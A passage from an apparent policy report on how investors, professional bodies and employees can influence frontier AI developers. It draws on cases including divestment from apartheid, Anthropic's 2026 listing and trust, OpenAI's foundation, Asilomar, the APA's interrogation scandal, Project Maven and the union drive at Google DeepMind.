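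The campaign against apartheid is the best-known test of exit. In the 1970s and 1980s, American universities, churches and pension funds sold shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan reported in 1999 that the boycott had little discernible effect on the value of these companies or on South African financial markets. Studies disagree about how share prices responded when companies announced they were leaving South Africa. Meznar, Nigh and Kwok found in 1994 that prices fell, while Posnikoff found in 1997 that they rose.

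Lenders had a much more visible effect. In 1985 the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. The currency plunged, and the government froze repayments on much of its foreign debt. The borrowers needed the money at once and could not replace it. Chase acted mainly to protect its own money, so this is better evidence that refusing to fund can work than that investors will refuse for moral reasons.

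Selling shares may still have helped politically. The campaign drew attention to apartheid before Congress imposed sanctions in 1986, and studies of share prices cannot measure any political effect.

### Why votes could work better

Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compare selling shares with voting in their 2022 article *Exit versus Voice*. In their model, if most investors care even slightly about other people, voting leads companies to the best outcome for society and selling does not. If most investors are purely selfish, selling works better than voting, though neither generally reaches the best outcome.

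Voting does well because an investor with a small stake pays very little for a safer decision. In simplified form, she votes for a safeguard when

λ × (H − c) > θ × c

where H is the harm it prevents, c is its cost to the company, θ is the fraction of the company she owns, and λ is how much she values a dollar for someone else compared with a dollar of her own. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $1 billion and prevents $5 billion of harm to outsiders. Someone who owns a millionth of the company loses $1,000 if it goes ahead, while everyone else gains about $4 billion overall. She will vote for it if λ is more than one four-millionth. A founder with 10 per cent of the shares would lose $100 million, so λ would have to be more than one fortieth.

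The model assumes that votes decide what the company does, and that voters know what the harm and the safeguard would cost. Shareholders in an AI company rarely know either. Fund managers also cast many of the votes on behalf of their clients, and usually have a duty to consider those clients' returns.

A small shareholder with a good financial argument can win seats on a large company's board. In 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02 per cent of the oil company ExxonMobil, argued that Exxon had invested shareholders' money badly and had not prepared for a future with lower demand for oil. The giant fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each supported some of its candidates, and it won three of the twelve board seats.

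Exxon then set a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which left out the emissions from burning its oil and gas. In 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a large American oil producer, for about $60 billion. In 2024 it sued two investors to keep their climate proposal off the ballot, and continued the case after they withdrew the proposal. Nobody knows what Exxon would have done without the new directors. But oil prices had risen sharply by 2022, and the financial case for restraint had weakened. Investors who support AI safety because it protects profits may likewise lose interest if safety stops protecting profits.

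### The 2026 votes at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta

Shareholders have shown little support for proposals about AI. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, reports that such proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta received 7.6 per cent support on average in 2026, down from 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 21.4 per cent in 2024.

The founders of Alphabet and Meta can defeat any ordinary proposal. Both companies have dual-class shares, a structure that gives founders more votes than their economic stake. The founders' special shares carry ten votes each, so they held 52.9 per cent of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8 per cent at Meta, despite owning less than 20 per cent of either company by value. If the founders oppose a proposal and everyone votes,

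support among other shareholders = reported support ÷ (1 − founders' share of votes)

At Alphabet, a proposal to give every share one vote received 31.2 per cent. The other shareholders held 47.1 per cent of the votes, so about 66 per cent of them, by voting power, must have supported it. The table shows the same calculation for other proposals.

| Proposal | Company | Reported support | Support without founders' votes |
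|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | Alphabet | 31.2% | 66% |
| One vote for every share | Meta | 26.5% | 68% |
| Report on the risks of misusing outside data in AI | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| Report on the risks of misusing outside data in AI | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| Report on AI, data centres and climate targets | Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
| Report on AI, data centres and climate targets | Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
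| Report on AI, data centres and climate targets | Amazon | 18.4% | 18% (no adjustment needed) |
| Make the audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |

Founder control decided the votes on giving shares equal voting rights, but the AI proposals would have lost even without founder control. Amazon has no founder shares with extra votes, and the climate proposal did about as well there as it did among outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta. Allowing for lower turnout changes little. If only 80 per cent of the outside votes at Alphabet were cast, outside support for the data proposal rises to about 30 per cent.

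Glass Lewis suggests that investors leave the details of oversight to boards unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. That could explain the poor result for the audit committee proposal. The mix of proposals changes every year, so the falling averages are weak evidence that investors are losing interest in AI safety. Mishra's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* reports that 13 AI proposals reached ballots across the American market by the end of June, on subjects such as data centres, privacy, misinformation and the workforce. These votes tell us little about how shareholders would vote on a well-argued proposal about biological weapons or loss of control.

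### Getting onto the ballot

Shareholder proposals now face an obstacle before any vote. For many years, a company that wanted to leave a proposal off its ballot usually asked the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to agree that the rules allowed it. In November 2025, the staff announced that they would not review most of these requests in the coming season.

Amazon's ballots suggest that the change mattered. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed with it on five, the investors withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none of those went to a vote. Glass Lewis found no such pattern at Alphabet, which tried to exclude one proposal, or at Meta, which tried to exclude none.

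The effect on the wider market is less clear. Mishra counts 275 environmental and social proposals filed by the end of June 2026, down from 482 a year earlier. Companies kept 59 of them off ballots, down from 111, so the share excluded hardly changed. Mishra thinks the SEC's decision pushed some investors towards private negotiation, but he suggests that companies have become less willing to negotiate because they expect proposals to lose. Private engagement depends partly on the threat of an embarrassing vote, and that threat is weaker when the company may be able to keep the proposal off the ballot.

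### Anthropic's flotation

The sale of shares in Anthropic gave investors a rare chance to refuse a frontier developer an enormous sum. SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, asked the lead underwriters, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, to postpone the sale. *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO* reports that the group also asked Anthropic to delay over safety concerns. On 10 November, the group urged prospective investors to be cautious.

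Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports that Anthropic sold its shares above the expected price range, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Trading began on 19 November. The public offering raised $93.5 billion, a small part of which went to existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares. Several of them sell chips or computing power to Anthropic, so they have little commercial reason to want it to slow down.

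Some investors had pushed back earlier, but over the price. On 6 November, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic may need to cut IPO ambitions as investors balk* relayed a report that a fall in technology shares had worried key investors, and that Anthropic might have to accept less than $1.5 trillion. SOC asked for a delay at the right time, while Anthropic was still raising money, but there were plenty of other buyers.

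### The founders and the trust

Public shareholders have even less power at Anthropic than at Alphabet. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five kinds of share:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One each, up to 49.9 per cent in total | Yes |
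| F | The seven founders, through one jointly owned company | 50.1 per cent on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

There is only one Class F share, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. The founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes even if they give away almost all their other shares. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders, so outside shareholders could sometimes decide the result. The share disappears if the number of founders in the jointly owned company stays below three for 90 days. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that until then public holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome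 of any matter".

Founder control could help or harm safety. It lets Anthropic's founders ignore shareholders who want faster releases as well as those who want more caution, and the votes at Alphabet and Meta suggest that those wanting caution would be a minority. The founders' financial stake is also small relative to their control. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth $20 billion at the offer price, or about 1.3 per cent of the company. A $1 billion safeguard would cost each founder about $13 million. Each has promised to give away 80 per cent of that stake, which would reduce the personal cost to about $2.7 million.

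The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to hold Anthropic to its mission. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, its trustees have no financial interest in the company and can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders' votes decide the other three. One of the trust's five seats is vacant. The current trustees are the health charity executive Neil Shah, who chairs the trust, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

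The trust's power over releases is mostly indirect. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks adequately and whether its plans for the model are acceptable. Sharma notes one exception, which applies when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger other companies already create. The board and the trust must then both approve the risk report. Otherwise, trustees who objected to a release would have to persuade the directors or replace them, which might take longer than the release itself.

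Others can also override the trust. In June, before Anthropic's prospectus was public, Fortune (2026) discussed a Harvard paper's warning that a supermajority of investors could end it. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. If he is right, the trust is still better protected from outside investors than many critics feared.

Outside shareholders would find it very hard to defend the trust in court. To enforce the trust agreement, an investor or group must hold at least 10 per cent of the eligible votes for a year, and keep that much until the lawsuit ends. If shares worth half the company carried eligible votes, a tenth of those shares would have cost about $75 billion at the offer price. More shareholders could bring a different kind of lawsuit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance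 profit against its stated mission and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware law lets shareholders with $2 million of a listed company's stock sue over that duty, but they would struggle to win because directors have broad discretion over the balance. According to experts interviewed for *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

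### Does a listing help safety?

TradeIdea's *The IPO Will Price AI Safety Risk* (2026) argues that investors will include safety risks in a listed company's share price because the company must disclose them. Anthropic's listing has produced more disclosure. AI Lab Watch once complained that the company had not published the terms of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but anyone can now read the trust agreement.

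Pricing is much less promising, because shareholders, like insurers, would bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic used the prospectus to play down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. That is a poor sign, because an investor who wanted caution would want the company to stress both.

Critics expect the listing to make Anthropic less cautious. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement on 18 November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The nonprofit complains that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI systems while promoting them to investors as a core advantage (Constantin 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). It also objects that in February Anthropic dropped its promises to pause on its own if necessary. Oliver Hart, who co-wrote *Exit versus Voice*, signed the statement.

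The flotation has made it easier for Anthropic to afford a pause. With the new money and the $131 billion it already had, the company has almost $250 billion before costs. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, so it could lose a quarter's revenue and still have more than 90 per cent of that cash. But it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, and delays would make those bills harder to pay. Whether it pauses probably depends less on how much cash it has than on whether its leaders will accept a lower share price and the loss of customers to rivals.

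Anthropic's mission does not seem to have lowered its share price much so far. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might value the shares less because the company must balance profit against public benefit. Investors still paid more than the expected range, so either they did not mind the mission or they did not expect it to cost them much.

Many future shareholders in frontier developers will have little choice about owning them. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* reports that state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's planned public offering, warning that public pension funds would probably become "forced buyers" through pooled investments. A fund that has to hold every company in an index cannot sell one of them in protest, and if it holds Anthropic shares, the founders can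 also outvote it.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. Since October 2025 the foundation has controlled the commercial company and owned 26 per cent of it. It can appoint and remove every director, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted these terms in an agreement with California's attorney general, who therefore has some reason to check that the company keeps to them.

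The foundation also has a larger financial conflict. If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the foundation's stake would lose $2.6 billion. The Anthropic trust's share would lose nothing if Anthropic's value fell for the same reason. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, says "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has limited the overlap in two cases. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, can attend commercial board meetings but not vote.

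OpenAI's history is a reason to doubt that formal power is enough. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, then took him back four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety. This is one of the clearest cases of investors changing a frontier developer's decision, and they used their influence to defeat the board responsible for overseeing the company.

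## Setting and enforcing professional rules

OpenAI's staff helped reverse the board's 2023 decision to remove Sam Altman as chief executive because the company could not run without them. Professions can also influence employers who depend on their members, but they do so through standing rules. In most countries, nobody may operate on a patient or sign the plans for a bridge without a licence. Licence holders owe a duty to patients or the public that takes priority over their employer's orders. A licensing board investigates complaints, and anyone who breaks the rules badly enough loses the right to practise.

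Suppose a manager tells an engineer to approve a bridge that she thinks is unsafe. Refusing would cost her the job, and $100,000 in pay while she looks for another. Approving it might cost her the licence, which is worth $2 million over the rest of her career. On money alone, she should refuse if

chance of losing the licence × value of the licence > cost of losing the job

which here means a chance above 5 per cent. Her employer would also struggle to find someone more obliging, because every licensed engineer has the same duty and a licence to lose.

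Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model. American licensing boards offered software engineers an exam from 2013, but their national council dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Engineers had little reason to get licensed because few employers needed licensed software engineers.

AI developers' staff can join a professional society with a code of ethics. The best known is the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Under its 2018 code, members should take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning, and may have to blow the whistle if managers ignore a danger. But the ACM's heaviest sanction is expulsion. If expulsion cost a researcher $5,000 in lost contacts and benefits, even certain expulsion for staying silent would be a smaller loss than being fired for blowing the whistle.

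A code could still work by persuasion. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a set of ethical dilemmas from software work. Those told to consider the ACM code made much the same choices as the rest, but reading a code once is a weak test of what years of training might do. A code also gives employees something to cite when they object, though it doesn't protect them if they do.

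### Anaesthesia

In the early 1980s American anaesthetists made up 3 per cent of insured doctors but accounted for 11 per cent of the money paid for patient injuries, and their malpractice premiums rose sharply. *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999) describes how the profession's society responded by studying insurers' files on claims that had ended. Volunteer anaesthetists read the files at 35 insurers and recorded more than 4,000 claims.

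Many of the worst injuries happened because patients could not breathe properly, sometimes after a doctor had put the breathing tube into the gullet instead of the windpipe. A pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath, could give early warning. The society drew on the claims when it wrote standards that required both devices, though Cheney does not say that the claims were necessary for it to act.

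Insurers also pushed for standards. Questions from Harvard's own malpractice insurer led the university's anaesthetists to write monitoring standards in the mid-1980s, according to *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987). Some insurers later gave discounts to anaesthetists who followed the society's standards. APSF's *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* describes the first agreements.

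The results looked impressive. The figures below come from Cheney, from Posner's *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution* (2001), and from Pierce's *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining*. Pierce had started the claims project as the society's president.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that involved death or brain damage | 56% in the 1970s | 31% in 1990–94 |
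| Claims that arose from breathing problems | 36% in the 1970s | 14% in the 1990s |
| Major claims for lack of oxygen at one Massachusetts insurer | 27 in the 18 months to December 1986 | None in 1988 |
| Anaesthetists' premiums at Harvard's insurer | 1988 level | 33% lower in 1989 |

Part of the 33 per cent came from a cut that applied to every specialty. In *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses* (1989), Holzer, the insurer's risk manager, credited the profession's safety work but admitted he did so "without benefit of scientific analysis".

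The shares of claims are also hard to interpret, because nobody knew how many anaesthetics the doctors had given. If severe claims had stayed at 56 while minor ones rose from 44 to 125, the severe share would have fallen to 31 per cent. Cheney thinks the fall in premiums makes this explanation less likely. The pattern of injuries also suggests that the monitors helped, because claims for unnoticed breathing failures dropped sharply while claims for difficult intubation, which a monitor would not prevent, stayed about the same.

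Randomised trials give weaker support for monitoring. Cochrane's *Does monitoring oxygen level with a pulse oximeter during and after surgery* reviews studies of 22,992 patients treated with or without an oximeter. The studies found fewer spells of low oxygen with oximeters, but no reduction in complications or deaths. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* notes that no trial was large enough to detect an effect on deaths. If the lack of a monitor killed one patient in 10,000, only about one such death would be expected among the roughly 11,500 unmonitored patients. The trials did not test capnographs.

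*Anesthesia safety* (Lagasse, 2002) reviewed death rates from 1966 to 2000 and found too little evidence to conclude that they had fallen. The monitoring standards probably did prevent some severe injuries, but nobody knows how many lives they saved. Anaesthetists had a strong reason to prevent injuries because they paid for them through their own insurance premiums. AI researchers don't pay for harm in this way, and AI insurers have no comparable set of claims to study.

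### Asilomar

Biologists have shown that researchers can stop dangerous work without a licensing system. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing together DNA from different species. Some feared that an altered gut bacterium might spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking researchers to pause the riskiest experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed".

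About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sorted experiments into four grades of risk and matched each to a level of containment. The measures ranged from laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench to airlocks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Riskier work also had to use weakened microbes that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists postponed some experiments, including any that copied toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

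The scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA set up no body to enforce their statement. They only urged colleagues to use it as a guide until national bodies wrote their own rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the American research, issued guidelines in June 1976. A scientist who ignored them could lose funding, which was nearly as bad as losing a licence. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* adds that other federal agencies made the few private laboratories comply. Frontier AI developers have no public funder that could enforce rules by withholding money.

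The Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, recounts that one working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against genetically altered weapons. The organisers left this out, although one of them, David Baltimore, had told the meeting that this was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare. The Soviet Union had already started a secret programme to use the technology for weapons. The pause may well have been universal among scientists who published their work, but it could not bind people who worked in secret.

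Critics also say that Asilomar kept legislators away. In *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology), Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha argue that scientists narrowed the debate to the risks they knew best and so shaped which forms of control society could consider. Berg himself recalled a fear that public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" (quoted in *Trust in Science*).

Biologists fought legislation. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill in 1977, but the governor vetoed it after what Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) calls "furious lobbying" by biologists. That year, 137 delegates to a scientific conference wrote to Congress opposing a bill from Senator Edward Kennedy, as Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, and none became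 law.

Lobbying was one of several reasons Kennedy's bill failed. Congress was divided, and two committee chairmen were feuding. Experiments were also turning out to be harmless, which led the NIH to relax its guidelines in 1979. Local politicians did pass laws. *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes how these laws multiplied around Boston, where biotechnology firms welcomed them because they made the rules predictable.

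If Asilomar did delay a federal law, the public lost little, because accidents with recombinant DNA have caused no epidemic. The same delay would do much more harm with a technology whose dangers turned out to be real.

### Psychologists and interrogation

After 2001, American military and intelligence agencies used psychologists to help interrogate prisoners. In 2005, a task force of the American Psychological Association (APA) concluded that psychologists could ethically take part in interrogations, but not in torture. *The ethics of interrogation and the American Psychological Association* (Olson, Soldz and Davis, 2008) criticises how briefly the task force met and how quickly the APA's board accepted its report. The task force included serving officers, and some members were in the chain of command at places where abuses had occurred, according to *“Enhanced” interrogation of detainees*.

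The American Psychological Association (APA) had already weakened psychologists' duty to put professional ethics above an employer's orders. From 2002, its ethics code let them follow the law or a governing authority if they could not resolve a conflict between those demands and their ethics. The association took until 2010 to rule out using this clause to excuse human rights abuses.

In 2014 the APA hired the lawyer David Hoffman to investigate. His 2015 report found that APA officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the guidelines loose. The APA officials' main motive was to please the department, an important employer of psychologists. Hoffman found no evidence that they knew about the programme of "enhanced" interrogation, but concluded that they had good reason to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided finding out. He also found that the association had mishandled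 ethics complaints to protect national security psychologists.

The former ethics director, another former APA official and three retired military psychologists reject these findings. They sued Hoffman, his law firm and the APA for defamation in 2017. They say the military had already banned abusive methods before the task force met, and that its guidelines supported the ban. If so, the guidelines were less permissive than Hoffman suggests, but this would not explain why APA officials worked so closely with the department they were supposed to constrain.

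Discipline did not work either. James Mitchell, one of the two psychologists who designed the CIA's interrogation programme, left the APA in 2006, so it could no longer discipline him. The Texas licensing board dismissed a complaint against him in 2011.

It is harder to tell whether a stricter APA would have stopped any of the abuse. The article on "enhanced" interrogation argues that the programmes would probably have continued unchanged. When the psychiatrists' association told its members in 2006 not to take part directly in interrogations, the Pentagon said it would try to use psychologists instead. But when the APA banned its members from national security interrogations in 2015, by 157 votes to 1, the military sharply cut psychologists' role at Guantánamo Bay, though most of the abuse had ended long before. The 2005 guidelines therefore seem to have helped legitimise the interrogations,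 and an enforceable rule adopted that year might have constrained them.

Frontier developers could gain similar influence over any future profession of AI safety, since they would employ many of its members.

### Rules for building AI and rules for using it

Doctors can lose their licences for using an AI system carelessly, but the people who trained the system are not licensed.

| Rules | Whom they cover | Heaviest sanction | What an offender can still do |
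|---|---|---|---|
| ACM and IEEE codes | Members, including some who build AI | Expulsion | Train and release models |
| British Computer Society code | Members, including some who build AI | Expulsion and loss of chartered status | Train and release models |
| Ethics review at AI conferences | Researchers who submit papers | Rejection of the paper | Publish elsewhere or put the work into a product |
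| Medical boards' rules | Doctors who use AI | Loss of licence | Work in AI, but not treat patients |
| Legal ethics rules | Lawyers who use AI | Disbarment | Work in AI, but not represent clients |
| Engineering boards' rules | Licensed engineers who use AI | Loss of licence | Work in AI, but not sign off designs |

Professional societies have mainly offered AI developers advice. The ACM published principles for generative AI in 2023, and the engineers' society IEEE has a standard on ethical design, but developers choose whether to follow either. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says such commitments are often significant, but argues that they also need to reach professions that use large amounts of data, such as health and finance. Those professions do have boards that could enforce them.

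Conferences have a little more power over academics, whose careers depend on publication. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began ethics reviews in 2020. Reviewers can refer a worrying paper to ethics specialists, and the organisers can ask for changes or reject the paper. But these reviews happen after the research is finished, and frontier developers do not need a conference's approval. OpenAI, for example, published its own report on GPT-4 in 2023 and left out most of the technical details.

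AI researchers also met at Asilomar, in 2017, and agreed on 23 AI principles that nobody enforces. *Getting democracy wrong* argues that the process restricted public engagement and strengthened industry's control over AI governance. Critics of the biologists' meeting made much the same complaint, but that meeting led to rules that a funder could enforce.

Researchers once threatened to boycott a university over a military AI centre. The South Korean university KAIST opened the centre in 2018 with the arms company Hanwha Systems, and local media reported plans for AI-based missiles and armed drones. On 4 April, more than 50 researchers from 30 countries announced that they would boycott "all collaborations with any part of KAIST", according to their letter, quoted in Fortune (2018). They wanted KAIST's president to promise that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful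 human control.

KAIST's president made the promise, and the boycott was over by 9 April, according to Conn's (2018) *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*. It is unclear whether KAIST gave anything up. The president denied ever intending to build such weapons, and Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* quotes him as saying that the centre would work on unmanned navigation, which is also useful for weapons. The researchers accepted his word without arranging any inspection, and the promise did not bind Hanwha.

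The threat worked quickly because a university needs visitors, joint projects and a good reputation among academics. A frontier developer depends much less on these, but it does depend on its own staff, who can collectively refuse work.

The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers must understand the AI tools they use, protect clients' secrets and check the output. Courts and state regulators can punish lawyers who do not. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over invented cases that ChatGPT had supplied. Colorado suspended another lawyer that year for filing invented cases and blaming an intern. The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for the care they provide when they use AI.

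*The Engineer's Dilemma* (2025) suggests that engineers' boards, besides punishing engineers, could require training in the pitfalls of machine learning. It also suggests that legislators might adopt the boards' guidelines if the boards agreed on a common set.

These rules make professionals check AI output more carefully, and may lead them to choose more reliable products. They do little about dangers that arise while a model is being trained, or about people who use AI without a professional. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) notes that lay users and AI agents increasingly initiate legal and medical advice themselves. A state can reserve this work for humans, but only by law, as Illinois did in 2025 when it banned AI therapy.

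*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) proposes new licences for an age when AI does much of a professional's thinking. One would make holders strictly liable for any AI output they sign. Legislators could extend this to AI developers by requiring a licensed person to sign the safety case for each frontier model. That person would have a reason to refuse, and the developer could not replace them with someone unlicensed. But a licensing board needs accepted methods for judging competence, such as the formula boiler engineers had for safe pressure, and no such formula exists yet for frontier models.

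## Refusing work and bargaining over AI

AI researchers are not licensed, but they may be very hard to replace. They can use this leverage by petitioning managers, protesting in public, resigning, forming a union or going on strike. Unions in other industries can limit how employers use AI, which puts more pressure on AI developers' customers than on the developers themselves.

### Why AI companies listen to their staff

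Lovely argues in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that researchers at the leading companies are irreplaceable for now, and notes that some can command pay packages worth a billion dollars. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is so worried about losing people that it has made no layoffs in years.

A company that cares only about money will give in to a strike when

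length of the delay × cost of each week's delay > cost of the concession

Suppose a strike would delay a new model by two weeks, each week of delay costs $200 million in sales, and the strikers want the company to drop a contract that earns it $100 million. Refusing their demand would cost the company $400 million, so it would drop the contract. If AI systems could do enough of the strikers' work to cut the delay to two days, refusing would cost only $57 million, and the company would keep the contract.

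Lovely therefore urges staff to use their power before AI can do AI research by itself. Their power may not decline steadily, though. If AI does nine-tenths of the work but cannot do the rest, the few people who can do the rest may be able to hold up all the work.

Staff also have a lot to lose, because much of their pay comes in shares that they forfeit if they leave too early. If a researcher with $3 million of unvested shares sees a 10 per cent chance of being fired for striking, her expected loss is $300,000. A concession that hurts the company also lowers the value of the shares she keeps. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise never to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million in vested shares, which was most of what he owned. OpenAI dropped the threat to departing employees' shares after the press reported it.

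### Project Maven and Google's return to military work

In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, under a contract called Project Maven. Thousands signed a petition and several resigned (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Google let the contract lapse in 2019. It also promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

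The protest changed what Google did, but according to Lovely, Palantir took over the work for the Pentagon. Computer Weekly notes that the military has reportedly used Maven for targeting in the Iran war.

Google's own restraint did not last either. In 2024 it fired 50 employees who had protested a contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its website. Early in 2026 nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 from OpenAI signed a letter opposing the use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. More than 600 Google employees later asked the company to refuse classified work. In late April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

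Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their position. Refusing the Pentagon had also become more damaging. Google's managers told staff in 2018 that Maven was worth $9 million. When Anthropic refused a similar deal in 2026, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. A refusal would have hurt Google badly, and it probably would have denied the Pentagon very little because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all signed.

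Lovely answers that staff at the other companies have leverage too, and that one successful refusal can encourage more. That is possible, but it requires staff at several companies to win at about the same time.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's founders had enough leverage to get written promises when they sold the company to Google in 2014. Lovely writes that Google agreed that the military would never use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. The board met once, in 2015. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google responded with higher pay and more shares for them and their staff. A union could make such promises harder to abandon because it could still object after the sale.

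The current campaign began among members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind's London office. They voted by 98 per cent to ask Google to recognise the CWU and another union, Unite, as their representatives. Only CWU members took part, and the vote only authorised the request, though many headlines reported that DeepMind's staff had "voted to unionise". CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) gives the percentage but not the number of voters, and dates the vote to May. Carroll's *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise* (2026) dates the vote to April and the letter to management to 5 May.

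The members want Google to restore its promise on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. They also want Google to deny the US and Israeli militaries access to its AI. A DeepMind employee in ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine* adds a demand for assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

Google turned down the request on 19 May but agreed to talks through ACAS, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. The two sides had 20 working days for the talks, which they could extend (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). If such talks fail, a union can go to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), a public body that can compel an employer to recognise it. The unions applied to the CAC in November. As of 1 December, the ballot of all eligible staff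 had not yet taken place.

Sources put the number of staff involved at about 1,000 (Nolan), over 1,000 (CWU) or 1,200 (Steinhorn). These figures are compatible, and the exact number depends on which jobs belong to the "bargaining unit", the group the union would represent. Employers and unions can disagree about this. The CWU's technology branch also represents the Wikimedia Foundation's British staff, and it disagreed with the foundation about whether the unit should include managers. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) reports that the dispute went to a CAC hearing in October.

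A union needs more yes votes than no votes to win. If 700 of 1,200 DeepMind staff voted, 351 yes votes would be enough. Before the law changed in 2026, the union would also have needed yes votes from 40 per cent of the whole unit, or 480 people.

The same reforms gave unions a right to enter workplaces. In November Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

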